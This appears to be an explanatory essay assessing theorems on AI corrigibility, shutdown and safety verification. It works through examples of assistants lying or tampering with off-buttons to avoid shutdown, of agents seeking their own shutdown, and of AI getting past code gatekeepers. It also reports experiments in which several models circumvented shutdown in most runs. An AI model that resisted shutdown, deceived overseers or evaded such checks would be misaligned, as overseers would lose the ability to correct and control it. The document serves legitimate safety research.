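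The appendix to the July 2025 version puts the limit on $\gamma$ at 1/3 in the best case. That figure comes from raising $\alpha_4$ and counting only that weight's own contribution to $B_{\max}$, but the three weights above it have to rise too. For larger values of $\gamma$, the appendix recommends clipping rewards to the range from $-C$ to $C$, which can't work when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more. With clipped rewards, a change of behaviour gains at most $2C$ in one round, but the condition requires a gain of more than $2C\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2C$ for those values of $\gamma$.

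The condition on $\gamma$ guards against a real incentive, even though the four safety utilities look like simple tests of one step at a time. A cleverer proof might loosen the condition, since some of the gap between 1/11 and more usual values may well come from crude bounds, but it could not remove it. Suppose Alice will switch the assistant off unless it tells her that her last trip went well, and it knows that the trip was a disaster. A lie lowers its truthfulness score by 8 once. If she switches it off, it can no longer wait for permission, so the deference utility gives it 0 instead of 8 in every later round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, those later rounds are worth 8 × 0.9/0.1 = 72 over a long run, so the assistant lies to stay on. For $\gamma$ of 2/3 or more, no permitted weights prevent this, because the weight on deference, $\alpha_1$, has to be larger than the weight on truthfulness, $\alpha_3$.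 Designers could remove this particular incentive by continuing to award the points for deference after a shutdown, but the theorem as stated relies instead on the assistant giving very little weight to the future.

Such an assistant creates a different difficulty once there are errors. For $T$ rounds, Theorem 3 bounds the probability of any violation by the size of the errors, divided by what is left of the margins, times

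$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

With $\gamma$ below 1/11, this factor exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds. The bound is then above 1, and the guarantee is vacuous, unless the errors are smaller than about a billionth of the smallest remaining margin. The factor is so large because the theorem measures the assistant's planning error from the first round, and a violation in the tenth round hardly affects the discounted total calculated from there. A larger $\gamma$ would keep the factor small but break the condition on the margins. If the planning error were measured afresh in every round, the bound would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds.

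Two other clauses give less than they appear to. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much control people have lost. For a run of ten rounds without violations, the stated bound allows a 96% chance that the meter passes 0.9. But the premises already imply that the meter stays at 0, because it starts at 0, can't fall below 0 and isn't expected to rise. The other clause covers agents that the assistant creates. They are corrigible because Nayebi defines the command for creating an agent so that the new agent inherits all five utilities. That definition doesn't cover a program that the assistant writes and somebody else runs.

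### A benefit with no room for error

Theorem 3 also guarantees that people end up no worse off than if they had switched the assistant off at the start. Let $g$ be the lowest expected task utility in any round of a run without violations. Switching off could have been worth as much as $B$ per round, so the proof guarantees only that each round of such a run contributes at least $g - B$. The paper notes that the result is informative only if $g \ge B$.

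But no task utility can exceed $B$, so $g$ can't either. That leaves $g = B$, which means every round without a violation goes as well as any round could. Even then, the theorem tolerates no error, because the amount it allows is proportional to $g - B$, which is 0. The February 2026 version keeps this clause unchanged.

This seems easy to repair by assuming, as the original game did, that switching off has a value of 0. A good round then contributes at least $g$. If $g$ is a fifth of $B$, people still benefit over a long run as long as the probability of a violation is at most one in six. Caution doesn't help, because it only implies that switching off is worth *at least* 0, and the proof needs an upper limit.

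### Is the rest ordinary machine learning?

Nayebi's case for the framework does not depend on these details. Most training today combines everything people want into one score, and nobody can tell from the score whether the AI will trade obedience for results. With separate utilities and fixed priorities, the designers know which utility should take priority. In the July 2025 version, Nayebi proposed ways to estimate each utility, such as checking claims against retrieved documents to estimate truthfulness. He concluded that what remains is "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization", and presented that as progress, because people can test and improve an estimate of truthfulness but can't easily find a hidden incentive. In the February 2026 version, he drops that conclusion and says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

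Separating the scores is a real gain. A team can count how often an assistant waits, and a bad result tells them what to fix. The difficulty is in what the theorems require of the estimates. Theorem 2, which covers a single round with errors, bounds the probability of a violation by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

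The $\Delta$'s are the margins, which are 3, 3 and 1 with the example weights. To keep the probability below 1%, the total error must be at most 0.006 on a score that ranges over 34 points.

The paper's abstract describes the error in the learned utilities as mean-squared error, the average that machine learning normally controls, but the theorem requires $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ to bound the error in *every* possible history. An estimate that is off by 10 points in one history out of a million and perfect in the rest has a mean-squared error of 0.0001, but its largest error is 10, which exceeds every margin. An assistant that searches for high scores is unusually likely to find that one history. The best network verifiers struggle to prove anything about all the slight variants of a single photograph, so a proof about all histories is far beyond them.

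The result depends even more on the other error term, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, which is the amount by which the assistant's behaviour falls short of the best possible score, *measured by the true utilities*. Since acting without permission loses at least $\Delta_1$ points, an assistant that falls short by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ on average acts without permission with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}/\Delta_1$. That already proves this part of the result, without using the learned estimates. The premise that the assistant almost always does what the true utilities reward is nearly the same claim as the conclusion. If training produces an assistant that waits only while somebody is watching, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ will be large, but the theorem doesn't help anyone detect this.

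The argument can be rebuilt in Nayebi's favour. Designers can measure how far an assistant falls short on the *learned* score. The true shortfall is at most that amount plus twice the error of the estimates. An average error is enough here, taken over the histories this assistant produces and those it would produce with its violations corrected. A team could sample such histories and check them. For hotel bookings, this would be ordinary machine learning. But checking a sample requires knowing the true scores, including whether each statement was true and what would have happened had the assistant done nothing. For an agent that reports on research nobody else has done, establishing these facts is again the problem of oversight.

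### A goal that leaves refusal open

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) takes a goal that somebody has already written and changes it so that the agent accepts corrections. The first step is to let the agent refuse corrections without penalty. The forum post *defining corrigible and useful goals* compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

In Hudson's example, an agent's direct route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to take the detour. Hudson then scores each action by what it would have been worth *if the agent had refused*, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The direct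 route now scores 10 with refusal and $10 + \delta$ with acceptance, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts any request.

This handles the case in which the off-switch game fails. The agent accepts the correction even when its original goal is badly wrong, because the same mistaken value appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. It also doesn't reduce performance until a correction arrives.

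This depends on several premises. The new agent must have a discount factor of exactly 0, so that it considers only the score of its current action. That is stricter than Nayebi's limit, but Hudson states it openly and compensates for it by including the long-term value under the old goal in the score. The original goal must assign no value to its own survival. For the claim about performance, the world must respond only to what the agent does, not to which goal it holds. This premise could fail if people inspect the agent's goal and treat it differently as a result. Every other way of blocking a correction must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and Hudson tells designers to build the system to ensure this.

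An engineer can work on that last premise, but the premise that the agent will learn this goal and no other is harder. Until the bonus works as intended, the designers have built an agent that can refuse. Carey's preferred remedy, a separate shutdown module, takes the opposite approach. Hudson reports that the transformation produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds where standard training did not. Instructions in the prompt alone greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

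### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a stranger design, in which the AI's main goal is to be shut down and it does useful work if it can't achieve that. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has an off switch just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should also be enough to get the AI out of the inner sandbox. For instance, if people worry about unrestricted web access, a single visit to a certain website could trigger the shutdown.

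Conitzer gives an informal theorem that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI this way, on four conditions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People will try out an AI in between, strong enough to escape but not yet dangerous, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- That AI will escape and press the switch immediately.
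- People will then stop building stronger AI.

The one-sentence proof is that before anyone builds a dangerous AI, they will have built one that switches itself off, and they will have stopped there. All the difficulty is in the conditions, as Conitzer acknowledges in writing that the purpose is to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof. The first condition requires a complete list of dangerous abilities. The third could fail if, say, earlier training taught the AI to complete every objective it receives, so that it delays the shutdown until the useful work is done.

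Developers have some control over the second condition, since they can increase a model's abilities in small steps and test it after each one. But they can't be sure in advance how large a step will be. The fourth condition depends entirely on the developers. When a profitable system switches itself off, its owners will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, and Conitzer expects that if they keep doing this, something will eventually go wrong.

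## Do impossibility theorems hide their difficulty too?

Pessimists about AI safety also have theorems. Some prove that a large class of AI agents will resist shutdown, and others prove that no program can reliably tell safe agents from dangerous ones. These results also depend on assumptions, so we can ask which systems they cover and how much of the pessimistic conclusion was already assumed.

### What should shutdown be worth?

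*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the five requirements for corrigibility and shows how hard it is to meet them by adjusting an agent's goal. The agent in the paper maximises a single score. If nobody presses its shutdown button, the score is the value of its normal work. If somebody does, the score is a fixed reward for shutting down.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to change that chance to 10% or 90%. If the reward for being shut down is 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average, but lowering the chance of a press is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent interferes. If the reward is 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but raising the chance is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself switched off. Soares and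 colleagues proved that an agent with such options will always interfere if the reward is low enough or high enough. In this example, however, the agent leaves the button alone for any reward between 7.75 and 10.25.

It is hard to keep the reward in that range as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a correction that always sets the expected value of being shut down equal to the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The corrected agent obeys the button and won't give up anything to influence whether people press it. But it also won't give up anything to make sure the machines it builds obey the button.

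The corrected agent also plans as if nobody will press the button, which can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

This proves that one formula fails. Soares and colleagues say only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the two goals would work, and they suggest that a different way of reasoning might fix the coin problem. They also worry that an agent with too large a shutdown reward might do harm to make people press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024), which defends agents that want to be shut down, calls this problem "not so serious" because such an agent will press its own off button if it can reach it.

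Nayebi proved more broadly that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. Each of these environments contains an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward. An agent that maximises its total reward takes that action as soon as it can. The result is true, but the description of the action already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Nayebi's own corrigible assistant would take the action too, because its five weighted scores also add up to a single number. The theorem about that assistant avoids the problem only because its game has no such action.

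The result also depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. An agent that evaluated future outcomes by its current goal, instead of by the rewards it would later receive, would have no reason to replace those rewards with a large constant.

### An agent that doesn't mind tampering

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, drops the assumption that the agent maximises a score. The agent only has preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible futures with a probability for each. It can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

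| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes that into account now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to tamper with the button, if everything else is the same |
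| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If it likes two lotteries equally, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y |

An agent that meets all six conditions reliably tries to prevent a press if it would rather keep running, and reliably tries to cause one if it would rather be shut down. To see why, suppose the chance of a press is 10% if the agent tries to prevent it, 50% if it does nothing and 90% if it tries to cause it. Since the agent doesn't care about the tampering itself, these options differ only in the chances they give to the same two outcomes. By Better Chances, the agent picks the option most likely to lead to the outcome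 it prefers.

This theorem would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests such agents are rare. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer when the lengths are equal. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always either prefers one life in a pair or ranks the two equally (a condition called Completeness), it can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs. A third theorem shows that, under similar conditions, even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give up some progress toward its goal now to influence the button later.

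Designers would not want to give up most of these conditions. An agent that violates Backward Induction, for example, doesn't think even one step ahead. The condition about tampering is the exception, because people would welcome an agent that dislikes tampering with its button. Nayebi's assistant violates this condition because it gets points for waiting.

But a mild dislike of tampering isn't enough. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to running and 0 to shutdown, and tampering lowers its utility by 3. If preventing a press raises the chance of running by 40 percentage points, the agent gains 4 and loses 3, so it still tampers. If tampering lowers its utility by 5 instead, it leaves the button alone until running is worth more than 12.5. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained in a dislike that is strong enough and covers every form of tampering, because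 people understand AI systems poorly and "button manipulation" is a complicated concept. This claim about training is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Thornley presents the theorems mainly as a guide for designers. To be sure an agent will leave its button alone, designers must be sure it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposes giving up Completeness and training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths.

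### From a button to a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof and asks what further assumptions are needed to conclude that people could not stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad illustrates the difference a request can make with his dog, who would rather eat whatever he finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

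A shutdown request could change the agent's behaviour in two ways. The agent might treat the request as evidence that carrying on would end badly, so it would prefer to be shut down and, by Thornley's theorem, would try to bring that about. Or the agent might care about respecting people's wishes, so it would object to tampering after a request, which violates the third condition. The theorem leads to a catastrophe only if we assume that agents will be badly mistaken about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even after an emphatic warning. Thorstad argues that this assumption is much stronger than the claim that AI won't always do what people want.

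Thorstad is right about what the theorem leaves out, but the reassuring account also depends on assumptions. As in the off-switch game, an agent has reason to defer only if it trusts the person's judgment enough, and a wrong goal or prior can destroy that trust. Thornley wanted a shutdown button because attempts to make AI care about the right things might fail. The theorem doesn't settle whether trained agents will care about being told to stop.

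Thorstad discusses some experimental evidence on this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%. Clear instructions therefore greatly reduced shutdown avoidance in these 2025 models, though nothing serious was at stake in the test.

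Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about how agents behave in situations they never met in training. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that earns the highest reward in the training situations. For every such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely goal that favours carrying on. The chance of shutdown is therefore at most a half, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of alternatives grows. This assumption implies that nothing an agent learns in training carries over to new situations. Thorstad objects that today's models do apply what they learn to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal ordinary pet snakes will probably also leave an albino one alone, even if its training included no albino snakes.

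Another worry is that pessimistic theorems lead designers to adopt remedies that make agents less useful. Thorstad's example is a small game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while an agent trained as Thornley proposes chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. This is a real loss when nobody minds the agent continuing, but indifference to the game's length also removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown.

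### What undecidability rules out

Nayebi also proved that no program can take any agent and any environment and always correctly determine whether the agent might ever do something catastrophic. Suppose such a program $V$ existed. For any program $P$, we could build an agent that only runs $P$ and then, if $P$ finishes, does something catastrophic. This agent is dangerous exactly when $P$ eventually finishes, so we could use $V$ to find out whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so $V$ cannot exist.

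The result covers every possible agent in every possible environment, with no time limit, and requires $V$ to answer every time. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe. The delivery robot's proof covers unlimited time, and the seL4 team proved their kernel correct for every input. Designers can also build a system to be easy to prove safe. A sound verifier avoids the theorem by sometimes answering "I don't know".

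Nayebi thinks the general result matters in practice because attackers could turn an agent designed to be easy to verify into almost any program. Nayebi also doubts that people would agree to use only the kinds of agents that a verifier can always judge. These are good reasons not to expect a universal detector of dangerous AI. But as long as the attackers have not also rewritten the gatekeeper, it can block a rewritten agent without analyzing it, by refusing to run anything that arrives without a valid proof. It would also block safe agents whose safety nobody has proved.

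The other option is to check only a limited number of steps. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if the probability of a violation within that limit is exactly 0, and presents a fast test based on repeated simulation. But the test passes an agent whenever the estimated probability is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten will usually pass. Simulation can support a claim that violations are rare, but it can't show that their probability is 0 or what happens after the last step.

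### Can a finite rulebook cover every safe program?

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether to run them. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, which the paper describes as opening a safe. The gatekeeper may approve a program only if there is a finite, machine-checkable certificate of compliance.

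If a program opens the safe, a record of the run up to that point proves it. But no finite record of a run can show that the safe will stay closed forever. For some programs a mathematical proof can show this, but Pérez-Acle proved that no sound rulebook has certificates for all the safe ones. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper came out.

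For any sound rulebook, there is even a recipe for a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Finding a certificate would therefore make that certificate false. A sound rulebook allows no false certificates, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

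A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take roughly the whole time limit on some programs. Even for programs that use only 64 bits of memory, the number of steps can be on the order of $2^{64}$, which takes nearly 600 years at a billion steps per second.

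Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that AI agents in use will fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and no forbidden ones. The Linux kernel already does something similar with a verifier that admits only the extensions it can prove safe. A crude list can exclude many safe programs. In a test on tiny machine models, a rule that banned every model that contained the forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

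The hard cases also seem to be rare unless somebody creates them on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The best reason to take the theorem seriously in practice is that an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper would not write random programs.

Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require programs to do something visible, such as publish a signed statement before acting. A finite record can show that a program did this. But the program can still open the safe after publishing the statement, so such a rule is easier to check partly because it protects less.

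### Two claims that go beyond their proofs

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single decisions, such as a self-driving car's response to one scene. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan proved that, for any sound formal system and any large enough $n$, the system cannot prove of any $x$ that

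$$x \text{ complies with the policy} \;\land\; K(x) > n$$

If it could, a short program could search all proofs until it found one of this kind, then output $x$. That program would be much shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts $K(x) > n$.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above a certain complexity, however powerful the computer, but this doesn't follow. The theorem rules out proving that a decision is both compliant and highly complex, and the difficulty is in proving the complexity. For example, if the policy is that a robot's commanded speed must be at most 10 m/s, a verifier only has to read the speed, even though the camera picture that led to the command may be extremely complex.

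Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This may be good engineering, but it doesn't avoid the supposed limit, because in the theorem a decision already counts as verified if any proof of its compliance exists.

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that software rules alone cannot make AI safe. Young shows that even a simplified version of checking whether an AI has understood its instructions consistently is NP-complete, and calls this intractable, which is true of the worst cases if P ≠ NP. But exact neural network verification is also NP-complete, and the best tool still solved 94% of the problems in the regular track of the 2026 competition.

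Young also argues that no specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. Let $O$ be the true answer to whether something is harmful and $I$ the specification. Young's theorem states that

$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

The right side is the total uncertainty about $O$, and the left side is how much of it the specification removes. By definition, the left side is smaller exactly when the specification leaves some doubt about $O$. The inequality therefore restates the premise that harm is too ambiguous to specify fully. Young's better support for that premise is that medicine has not fully defined harm after thousands of years of trying.

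Young's remedy is to add physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. The limiter on the delivery robot's motor is one example. Such limits offer much less protection against an AI that does harm by what it tells people.

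## Does the number of assumptions tell us anything?

Thornley's theorem about shutdown has six conditions, the delivery robot's braking proof has six premises, and the first seL4 proof had five assumptions. One could compare safety results by the length of such lists, and some proposals come close to doing this.

### Proposals to rank approaches by their assumptions

In February 2023 Dougherty, an engineer who works with machine-checked proofs, published a forum post against relying on formal proof for AI alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend). A commenter suggested making a table with a row for each approach to alignment and a column for each assumption. People would rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are overall, and make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better grounded ones. One broad assumption the commenter gave was that an AI trained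 purely by self-supervised learning, such as predicting the next word of a text, never behaves strategically. The commenter thought this assumption was almost certainly impossible to justify, but a good starting point for reasoning about other approaches.

One respondent doubted that such an exercise would help with the hard parts of alignment research. In a young field, people do most of the work before they can state what they are assuming, and a proof tool does not check whether its premises are true.

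*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* got the second half of its title from a similar suggestion. The post argues that engineers could make a car provably safe by combining a verified kernel, measured failure rates for the sensors, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of rules for driving without causing accidents. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where a car may meet things its designers never considered. He proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" ("modulo" is mathematical jargon for "apart from") and wanted to measure progress by how far researchers can "shrink those assumptions". The writer agreed and changed the title, but maintained that the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents is achievable. Another reader had given similar feedback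 when the term "provable safety" was new.

Both proposals called for more than counting assumptions. "Well grounded" refers to their quality, and "shrink" could mean fewer assumptions or less demanding ones. Still, a table with a column for each assumption makes the ticks very easy to count.

Zarncke (2026), in *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, built a table much like the one the reader had in mind, with research programmes as rows and open problems as columns. He turned each open problem into a proposition that can be true or false and declared these propositions as axioms in Lean, which accepts axioms without proof. His code includes a script for checking the "axiom budget". But the number of propositions kept changing as he worked, while alignment remained just as hard. He named 11 open problems and ended up with 13 columns, because value learning and corrigibility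 each turned out to contain two questions. He then divided another problem into three, which makes 15, but left this division out of the table because he couldn't sort the evidence that finely.

### Joining and splitting

We can turn any finite list of assumptions into a single assumption by joining the items with "and". The robot's six premises become "the robot and its surroundings are as the model describes", and the proof still works.

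Splitting is just as easy. For any statements $A$ and $B$,

$$A \;\Leftrightarrow\; (A \lor B) \land (A \lor \lnot B)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". Let $A$ be "the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s²" and $B$ "the floor is wet". The right side then consists of two assumptions, that the brakes deliver this on dry floors and that they deliver it on wet ones. If we also split by whether the robot is loaded, whether the brake pads are new and so on, ten such yes-or-no questions turn one assumption into 1,024. It doesn't help to forbid assumptions that follow from the others, because good brakes on dry floors don't imply good brakes on wet ones.

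An assumption can also move into the conclusion. "If $A_1$ and $A_2$, then $C$" is logically the same as "if $A_1$, then ($C$ if $A_2$)", which has one fewer assumption and a more complicated conclusion. The car post originally stated that under certain conditions, cars that follow RSS will only *have* accidents if their sensors are wrong. After an argument in the comments, the writer changed "have" to "cause", which had a similar effect. A crash that is a reckless driver's fault no longer contradicts the claim, so part of the assumption about other drivers is now in the meaning of "cause". A passenger who wants to know how likely she is to get hurt has to make that part explicit again.

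A more extreme case in Zarncke's code is a theorem about debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge. The theorem is that a small version of the debate reaches the right verdict if the judge is right about every elementary claim, and its proof uses none of the declared axioms. A commenter pointed out that such a judge could work out the answer without any debaters, and Zarncke agreed. The result is perfect by the axiom count, but all the difficulty of overseeing an AI is in the condition on the judge.

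### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Counting assumptions also favours authors who leave some out. The first version of the claim about RSS had two conditions: other cars obey the rules, and the sensors are right. After critics brought up pedestrians, slippery roads and obstructions, the writer added that no pedestrian jumps out away from a crossing, nobody does anything similar that the car can't dodge, nobody commits other illegal acts, and there are no acts of God such as meteors or lightning. This roughly tripled the length of the list without changing the RSS proof or the danger on the road. Anyone who preferred the shorter list would have chosen the version with the mistakes. Even the longer list omits slippery roads, which the writer regards as a matter for ordinary engineering analysis.

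The 104 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed contained 423 explicit assumptions, or about four each. The delivery robot's proof has six, though it is only a few lines of school physics, so most of those papers surely depend on more assumptions than they list. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI similarly complain that strategies relying on testing depend on assumptions about the world that hardly anyone states. Counting stated assumptions would therefore favor those strategies.

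### How likely is it that they all hold?

The probability that all the assumptions are true together is a much better measure than their number, and it doesn't depend on the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that logically equivalent statements always have the same probability. If the robot's six premises have a 90% chance of all being true, so does the single sentence that joins them with "and".

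Suppose one guarantee has ten assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, and another has two, each 80% likely. The chance that all of them hold depends on how their failures are related:

| | Ten assumptions at 0.99 | Two assumptions at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At most one ever fails at a time | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.904 | 0.64 |
| All fail together or not at all | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The top row is the lowest possible value, which occurs when failures never overlap and their probabilities add up, as they did for the robot and the glass door. The bottom row is the highest possible value, because a list can't be more likely to hold than its least likely item. Here the guarantee with ten assumptions is safer to rely on however the assumptions depend on each other, since its lowest value, 0.90, is above the other's highest, 0.80.

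The top row follows from a general rule that Suppes proved in 1966. In any valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The number of premises therefore matters when everything else is fixed, and a long list of individually reasonable assumptions can be very unlikely to all be true. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.90 for a list of 10, 0.5 for a list of 69, and 0.37 for a list of 100.

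A safer system sometimes has a longer list of assumptions. Suppose the robot's brakes work with probability 0.95 and its one sensor works with probability 0.9, independently. The robot fails to stop about 14.5% of the time. If we add a second, equally good sensor and either one is enough, it fails only about 6% of the time, although the list now has three parts instead of two. Adding the failure probabilities of all three parts gives an upper limit of 25% on the robot's failure rate, which is correct but makes the better robot look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined rule that gives less weight to premises that can stand in for one another. Each sensor gets a weight of one half, so the limit drops to 15%. We can't guarantee a lower limit without knowing how the sensors' failures are related, because fog might block both at once.

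An unproved assumption may be a very good one. A commenter on *Why theorems*, a forum essay defending theorems in AI safety, said they would be comfortable switching on an AI that is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, even without a proof of the conjecture. That guarantee would have one assumption. The guarantee "if the AI always does what is best for people, it is safe" also has one assumption, but nobody should be comfortable relying on it.

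### A warning about multiplying long lists

Nobody has measured probabilities for most assumptions about AI, so people have to estimate them. Yudkowsky warns of an error in such estimates that he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

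Yudkowsky blames three habits. People multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, when they should estimate each one assuming that all the earlier stages went well. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

All three habits can distort a judgement about a safety proof. Suppose a proof assumes that each of ten cameras from the same factory works in low sun, and there is a 20% chance that the whole batch has a bad coating. Multiplying 0.8 by itself ten times gives 11%, but the right answer is 80%, because if one camera works they all do. A conclusion can also hold when a premise is false, as with the robot that stops in time even though its brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. The reluctance to use extreme numbers can do the most damage. If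 twenty independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of holding, there is a 12% chance that they all hold, but at 99.9% each, the chance is 98%. A critic who writes "90%" next to a tested speed limiter just to seem modest can make a sound guarantee look worthless.

Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction project broke questions into stages "all the time". The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it only as a "purported" fallacy.

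The multiplication is correct if every factor is conditional on the ones before it. The errors come from estimating the factors, which is a reason to measure whatever one can. Engineers can test a speed limiter thousands of times, but they may have nothing better than a guess for "the overseer will notice a dangerous plan". Multiplying that guess by nineteen well-measured numbers doesn't make it more reliable.

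### Conditions that somebody can choose

Counting assumptions also ignores the difference between decisions and facts. Nayebi's first theorem requires three inequalities between the weights in the assistant's score, and the designers can satisfy all three by setting the weights to 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. To conclude that people benefit, Nayebi also has to assume that the overseer is vigilant, which depends on how tired, busy and well informed that person is. A proof that needed only one of the inequalities would shorten the list by two items and make hardly anybody safer, while a proof that didn't need vigilance would shorten it by one item and solve a large part of the problem of oversight.

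The car post has the same mixture. A manufacturer can program its own car to keep the distance that RSS requires, but it can't control the driver behind. The post calls this a limit on the proof. It adds that people who attack a self-driving car without breaking any traffic law can still face criminal charges, including attempted murder. Laws like these make good behaviour more likely, so society, unlike the manufacturer, has some control over whether the assumption about other people holds.

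Some choices have serious drawbacks. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds needs a discount factor below 1/11. Designers can set it that low, but the resulting assistant hardly plans ahead. Writing a condition into the design also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that meets it. For a condition that somebody can choose, it is more useful to ask what designers give up by meeting it, and who will check that the finished system does.

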